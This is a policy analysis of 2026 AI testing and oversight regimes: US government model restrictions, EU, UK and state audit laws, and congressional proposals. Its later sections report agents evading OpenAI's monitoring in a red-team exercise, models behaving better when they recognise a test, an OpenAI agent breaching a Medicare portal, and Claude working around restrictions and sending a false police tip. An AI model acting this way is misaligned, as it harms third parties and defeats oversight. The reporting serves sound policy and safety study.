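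The critics have a good case about June, when officials went through a list of OpenAI's customers and decided who could have the product, which is close to what a licensing office does. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to everyone else. OpenAI agreed to its restrictions two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, and Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news". Politico, cited by Bove, reported that Anthropic had turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, OpenAI agreed after a company that refused had faced compulsion. Still, OpenAI had been talking to the government since before the shutdown, and might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

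The evidence since August is weaker. Officials asked for no changes to Astra, which fits the government's account, but a licensing office would also have let through a model it was happy with. A developer launching a model over the government's objections would be a real test, but no such case has become public. The system is probably best described as a voluntary review backed by a power to restrict models, which the government has used once and has said it may use again. China's regulator has routinely checked public chatbots before launch since 2023, whereas the American government has intervened against two companies, both in the same month.

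### Criteria, equal treatment and appeal

Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing the hacking tasks would risk contamination and a public threshold might tempt a developer to tune a model to score just below it. But neither reason applies to who may ask for a review, who carries it out, how long it takes or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Chinese officials also keep their own tests private, but China's published standard contains pass marks and a list of risks. An American developer that missed the August briefings has less information than that.

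The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related problem. The NSA's director has the deciding role in both setting the standard and judging which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres work for the government under contracts that limit outside business, so they don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but much of the staff and secure space it needs already exists.

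The public also has few test results to judge by. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI has since published more work, including an assessment of a Chinese model.

Without criteria, it is hard to know whether the government treated the companies fairly. Some differences have innocent explanations. Fable was already on the market when the concern arose, so officials couldn't ask Anthropic for a slower launch. It is harder to explain why GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below Critical, got stricter treatment than Astra, which it rated Critical. Astra may have had better safeguards, or officials may have been more confident by September. Anthropic's complaint that GPT-5.5 could find the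 same minor flaws but faced no export controls is similarly hard to answer. The Center for American Progress worries about worse cases, such as only one political party getting early access to a model before an election. This is hypothetical, but under the current arrangements outsiders might never find out if it happened.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and the order gave it no right to a hearing. A company can still go to court, as Anthropic did over the "supply chain risk" label, but that case has been running since the spring. A frontier model may have a successor within three months, so an appeal would have to be decided within days to be of much use.

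In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Several bills now before Congress deal with parts of this.

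## The European Union, the United Kingdom and US states: laws on outside evaluators

The European Union, Britain and several American states have all tried ways of involving outsiders in testing AI models while leaving developers to decide whether to release them. They ask the outsiders to do quite different things.

The main difference is between an audit and an evaluation. An auditor reads a company's records to check whether it followed its own safety policy. An evaluator tests the model and judges how dangerous it is. A company with a weak policy and a dangerous model could pass an audit just by following the policy. Evaluations come closer to what most people want to know, but they are harder to do well. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that it is still very difficult to build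 tests that reliably measure what assessors intend to measure.

### The European Union: outside evaluators, with two exceptions

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10^25. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below this threshold. The threshold in the American state laws is 10^26, ten times as high. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state.

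Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. But the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part, as CSIS points out. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting its duties under the Act.

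The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before releasing a new model, a company that has signed the code gets qualified outside evaluators to test the model for these risks, in addition to running its own tests.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

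The first exception probably won't help much with frontier models, because companies usually release each new one to outperform the last. The second could matter more, because few organisations can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and the large developers now release new models every two or three months. A company could search honestly and still find that every qualified evaluator is busy.

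Evaluators who do take part should get adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, they may get access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards or to some of its internal calculations. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had three days with Astra. The code also forbids the developer to store and analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which lowers the risk of contamination.

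The results go mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The developer sends the office a report on the model, and either includes any outside evaluators' reports or explains why there are none.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, it can start an evaluation if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the results are bad, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

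Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluators and normally pays them. When the Commission orders its own evaluation, it chooses and pays them itself. This gives the EU a check on evaluators who are too lenient with their clients, but the Commission must first suspect a problem.

### Britain: testers who may create illegal images

Britain has dealt with a narrower problem, which is that developers might commit a crime by testing whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images is illegal there, including realistic ones made with AI. Developers could search the training pictures for known abuse images, or try related requests that are legal, but neither method directly shows whether the generator can produce illegal images.

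In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise organisations to test whether AI models can generate child abuse images. The government named AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. At the time, the IWF said its reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. Once the bill passes, ministers still have to choose the testers and set conditions for handling the images.

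The measure permits testing but doesn't require it. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the measure but said that testing must not be optional. Ministers choose the testers, so a developer can't appoint a friendly one. To test an unreleased model, the IWF would still need the developer to hand over a copy. It could test an open image model without the developer's help, but only after the model's release.

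### California and New York: reporting whether outsiders took part

Several US states have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, put most of their duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

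Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside checks. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require the hiring of an outside auditor, then removed the requirement before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had this requirement, but legislators dropped it amid fierce opposition. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* attributes the change in New York to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists greater transparency among its aims.

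Only a duty to disclose remains. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can comply by saying that they weren't involved at all. Readers can at least see which companies use outside evaluators, and a company may not want to be the only one that doesn't use them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this as a first step. The companies know most about the technology, so California lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can then use to write better laws. The report accepts that California will need to strengthen verification. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the laws of California,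 New York and Illinois. Bailey also thinks compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against outside evaluators, who can change their tests whenever the models change.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes outside audits compulsory (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first American law to require yearly compliance audits by a third party. A bill in Michigan would impose a similar duty but is not close to passing.

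The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 to check whether the company has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. It also doesn't tie the audit to a release, so at Anthropic's recent pace, one yearly audit would cover four or five versions of Fable.

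The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published in redacted form. The company may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest forms of bribery, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so losing a single client could hurt the auditor.

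An audit can still have consequences, because a company has to comply with its own framework. An auditor who finds that it skipped a promised test has found a possible violation of the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each violation, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The law also gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less in their frameworks, since they then have fewer commitments to break.

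OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. Several technology trade groups opposed it, including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They argued that it was too early to require audits when there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this a weak argument. It does seem weaker now that legislators have moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, but the extra year doesn't guarantee that good auditors will exist by then.

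### California's rules for auditors

California, by contrast, has started with rules for the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

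Neither law seems to fill the gap that SB 53 left. The California Senate's *Too many AI cooks in the kitchen?* described SB 813's safety assessments as voluntary when it was still a bill. SB 53 requires no audits, and the registry covers only those that another state law already requires, judging by an earlier version of its bill analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

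The registry could still be useful if California later makes audits of frontier models compulsory. The state would already have a list of auditors and some information about how they work, which the trade groups said was missing in Illinois. One version of AB 1405, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, requires auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to judge whether they meet industry standards.

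### Massachusetts: an evaluation every 120 days

The most demanding American proposal is in an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed in late July 2026. An amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It would also require large frontier developers to have outsiders evaluate their models at least once every 120 days.

The evaluators would independently judge each type of catastrophic risk, taking the company's safeguards into account. They would also assess how well the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes the other risks worse or harder to monitor. They would review the company's own risk report, which it must update at least every 180 days, and would have to say whether they disagreed with any of its claims and whether the redactions were justified. Having seen the full text, they would be much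 better able than the public to catch misuse of redactions.

The Massachusetts rule would give the evaluators access to the company's "most capable frontier models". The risk report has to cover models that the company uses only in-house if they are well ahead of anything it has released. The rule could therefore give outsiders access to an unreleased model, even though it doesn't tie evaluations to releases. But because evaluations follow a fixed timetable, a company could release and replace a model between them. If evaluators had examined Anthropic's models on 8 June 2026, the next evaluation would have been due by 6 October. Between those dates, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and replaced it with Fable 5.1.

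In Massachusetts, the evaluators would publish their report within 30 days of giving it to the company, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. In Illinois, the company publishes the auditor's report. Massachusetts couldn't use a bad evaluation to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The main penalty would be publicity, which might still matter to a company's customers and insurers, or to regulators elsewhere.

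Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill but disagree about the Massachusetts one. Anthropic calls it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI warns that the evaluations would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks, and wants states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

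The comparison describes the difference fairly well, but it doesn't settle which approach is better. A car inspector can check only the lights because the manufacturer had to show that the engine was safe before selling the car, and American developers have no such duty. The amendment gives little support to OpenAI's worry about delay, because developers wouldn't have to wait for an evaluation before launching a model. The company's concern about cost is stronger. Its staff would have to support several evaluations a year in one state, and other states might ask for slightly different ones. But OpenAI has already accepted outside evaluation under the EU's code, so it could presumably reuse some of that work.

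CCIA and SIIA (2026), trade groups that represent technology and software companies, told legislators that the yearly audit in an earlier version of the bill raised serious practical problems.

The developer would choose the evaluator here too, but the rules on independence are stricter than in Illinois. An evaluator may have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, and must tell the attorney general about its funding and its other recent work for the company. The developer may still pay it at market rates. It is hard to say when an evaluator becomes dependent on a regular client, and with three evaluations a year that could happen quickly. The amendment partly addresses this. The attorney general would arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides the money, and the developer could pay only if there was no such funding. The attorney general would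 also look into licensing evaluators, and could publish ratings of them based partly on how often they had found real problems, which would give them a commercial reason to be strict.

These rules may not become law. The House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the bill without any rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a joint text since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill will fail. In early December, the chair of the House's Ways and Means Committee, which handles the budget, said that legislators might not complete all 12 bills under negotiation, while the chair of the Senate's equivalent committee was more optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who left these rules out of the original proposal, would also have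 to accept them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the meantime, two developers have voluntarily given outsiders more access than any of the state laws requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

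OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's earlier work at OpenAI is good evidence that this kind of access is useful. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that the researchers found several ways for an agent to evade it. When they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended it to all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable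 models. An evaluator with access only to the finished product could not have found this gap. An auditor of the Illinois type might have missed it too, unless OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor those runs.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a regulator's powers, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR's policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it can't do this work without access.

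A California bill, the Assure Act, would legally require third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

Most of these arrangements let the developer choose who examines it:

| Arrangement | Outsiders' task | Who chooses them | Who pays | What the public sees | After a bad result |
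|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Test new models before release, with two exceptions | Developer | Normally the developer | A summary at most | Commission can order changes or a recall |
| EU Commission's own evaluation | Test a model that raises doubts | Commission | Commission | No fixed rule | Same, plus fines |
| UK authorised testers | Check whether a model can make illegal images | Ministers | Presumably the tester | Nothing required | Nothing automatic |
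| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | None required | Developer | Developer | How far outsiders were involved | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Redacted report | Up to $3 million per violation |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Yearly audit, plus an evaluation at least every 120 days | Developer | Developer, unless other funding exists | Redacted reports | Publicity, but no power to halt development |
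| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Examine models and internal systems | Developer | METR takes no fees for evaluations | Evaluators' reports, with some redactions | Developer decides |

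## Proposals before the US Congress, and the case for and against mandatory testing

Several federal proposals would require frontier developers to submit their models to outside tests. They differ on who should do the testing and whether a bad result could stop a launch. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

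### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU uses the same computing threshold.

These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a system card with each materially more capable model and a risk report at least every six months. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and publish an opinion on whether the report's main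 claims were right. As in the Massachusetts amendment, the review isn't tied to a launch, so it could come after the public has the model.

Anthropic offers legislators several options for blocking a release. A government agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the reports found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further launches until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit this power by requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, says the company supported the state transparency laws but no longer thinks transparency is enough.

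In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

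This is much narrower than the June framework. The "imminent" condition is especially hard to meet, because a tester can show that a model could help build a weapon but usually can't show that someone is about to use it for that. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might even make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department had no casualty threshold to meet when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said that the draft reflected its published proposals. After safety advocates objected, it promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

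### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's plan, also from June, would have the government test models but give it no power to stop a launch. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the plan with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to launch and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty.

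Khan points out that the rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose five developers each release a frontier model every 11 weeks, about Anthropic's recent pace. CAISI would have to evaluate about 24 models a year and, at 30 days each, would average two at a time. But launches tend to cluster, as Fable 5.1 and Astra did in September, so four or five models could easily arrive in the same month. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of letting the model through automatically.

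OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, though its plan is still a policy paper. Khan's main worry is that Congress could override those laws at once while CAISI would need years to develop some of its tests, leaving no working state or federal rules in the meantime.

### The Senate draft and the House bill

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved, have led Senate talks on a bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The commerce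 secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care doesn't by itself require outside testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described who runs the tests as the main fight.

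The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Michael Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, so they may see little reason to settle before then. Cantwell will probably have more influence over the next draft, and has already published her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

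Two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act in July with Democratic support. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

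### Two later proposals that reach beyond release

On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The bill would require independent safety tests before dangerous systems are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones. The word "used" could cover models that a company runs only in-house. The institute has not named a sponsor in Congress.

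Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar a few days earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government influence over the pace of development. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

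| Proposal | Who tests | When | Power to stop a release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developer and an outside evaluator | Developer by launch, evaluator at regular intervals | Yes, with optional limits | Policy paper; related draft bill under revision |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before release, unless CAISI misses the deadline | No | Policy paper |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Undecided | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled in September |
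| Future of Life Institute's bill | Independent testers | Before use or deployment | Yes, including outright bans | Published 4 December, no named sponsor |
| Amodei's November outline | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | During development too | Yes, and over risky training | Outline for legislators |

### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, its own leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a launch. The company stood to earn a great deal from the product. Its leaders may well have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the judgement was honest or just convenient unless someone else checks it.

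Developers know their own models best, which is a good reason to make them cooperate with testers, but they can still miss faults. METR, for example, found ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring that the company had not fixed.

A second reason for a mandate is that many of the people who could be harmed have no dealings with the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Patients whose records are in a government database can't protect themselves from such an attack by cancelling a subscription. Economists call this an externality, because the developer gets the revenue from a launch while other people bear part of the risk.

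Courts could make developers pay for such harm, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue them. Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful without requiring the government to predict which models are dangerous. But they work badly for catastrophes. Khan observes that damages awarded afterwards don't undo the event. A victim may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, and the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

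Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and a thorough test takes a month. If only one tests, the other gets a month of sales with the better product. Each therefore has a reason to skip the test whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. If the law makes both wait, neither falls behind the other by being careful.

Amodei's own theory of a "race to the top", by contrast, is that good safety practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them without being forced to. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic did. But a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, and Amodei now wants legislation as well.

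### Delay, cost and the advantage to large firms

A compulsory test delays release. If it adds 30 days to every release, the public will always have models that are a month older than they might have been. AI progress doesn't slow by a month each time, because the developer can train the next model while officials test the current one. Still, a hospital might get a better diagnostic tool a month late, and a security team might wait a month for help in finding flaws.

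Developers could partly address this by releasing such a model in stages, starting with trusted partners, as the June executive order allows. Tests could also be shorter for small updates. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, which seems sensible, though developers would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

Cost is a bigger problem for companies that have only just become large enough for the rules to cover them than for larger ones. Khan compares the requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The House draft that Khan examined implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, or roughly $4 million per model if CAISI spent all of it on evaluating 24 models. A developer with $500 million in revenue that paid for four such evaluations a year would spend about 3% of its revenue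 on them, compared with 0.03% for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026) shares some of this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but from nearly the opposite position. Karpf wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. Hashim thinks Anthropic's commercial interests made its leaked bill too weak.

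These complaints support different remedies. If rules might keep out small rivals, Congress can set high thresholds and fund the tests with public money or a revenue-based levy. If large firms might write themselves an easy test, independent experts should design it. Khan thinks the second danger would outlast any particular statute, because whoever designs the measurements decides what counts as dangerous. Neither problem justifies leaving all the testing to the large firms, which would give them even more control over the results.

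### Political abuse

One objection to mandatory testing is that an official who can block a dangerous model can also block one from a company the president dislikes. The restrictions of June 2026 and Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon make this objection hard to dismiss.

But those events took place without a testing law. A statute could make abuse harder by requiring officials to state their grounds and treat equally capable models alike, and by giving the developer a quick court hearing. OpenAI would avoid the problem by giving CAISI no veto, but then nobody could stop a developer from launching a model despite alarming test results.

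Anthropic's framework probably contains the best compromise. In an emergency, the agency could impose a restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A hostile administration could still use this to damage a company, but the company would at least know how long the restriction could last and what the government had to prove.

### Too few testers, and models outside the law

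Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If testing became mandatory now, the tests might be rushed and the reports more reassuring than they should be, yet the developer could still point to a certificate.

Congress could phase in mandatory testing, starting with the few companies at the frontier. Khan estimates there are about five, few enough for the government to test their models directly instead of building a private industry of certified assessors. Government testers would also have easier access to classified information about weapons. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and many of the best candidates would come from those companies and might hope to return. Congress should keep state laws in force until the federal testers can do the job.

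Mandatory testing in the US wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If that model had the same dangerous abilities as an American model that officials were holding back, the delay would achieve little and American companies would lose business.

How much this matters depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears. If that takes six months, the test has still given people that time to repair software or prepare for new kinds of attack. The government can test foreign models after publication, as CAISI already does with Chinese ones, and learn what to prepare for. A law should also cover American open models, which the White House's August framework exempts even though nobody can recall them after release.

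### What a good test found in December

All these arguments assume that testers can learn something useful. The clearest recent example is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company's network. The institute had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in.

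Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows what the models might do for someone who stole them or got past their safeguards, against a network that nobody was defending. It does not show that a ChatGPT subscriber could break into a well-run company for $168. The result is still very useful for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be.

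A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and eight months later the institute reported that a model had beaten its hardest one. If Congress had written the April test into a statute, that law would already be out of date. The report came 89 days after Astra's public launch. The institute may have told OpenAI privately much earlier, but the public learned the result only when the model was already in wide use.

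### Models that recognise a test

A successful break-in on the network test shows that the model has the ability under those conditions, because a model can't fake one. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back.

Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one evaluation and one real conversation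 at random, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time.

Models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and found causal evidence that models took fewer of them when they were aware of being evaluated. Both studies used models that are now old, but Apollo's results for Astra suggest that the problem remains.

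A mandate should therefore treat the two kinds of result differently. A demonstrated dangerous ability gives officials good grounds to demand strong safeguards, but good behavior in a short test is only modest evidence that a model will behave well for millions of users. Longer access, more realistic settings and a look at the model's internal calculations would provide better evidence.

### Incidents before release

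A test at launch also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In September, a research model at the company gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and now runs frontier training without live internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

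Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

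Testing caused some of these incidents. A law that only required more tests could lead to more of them, so it should also require testers to contain the model properly.

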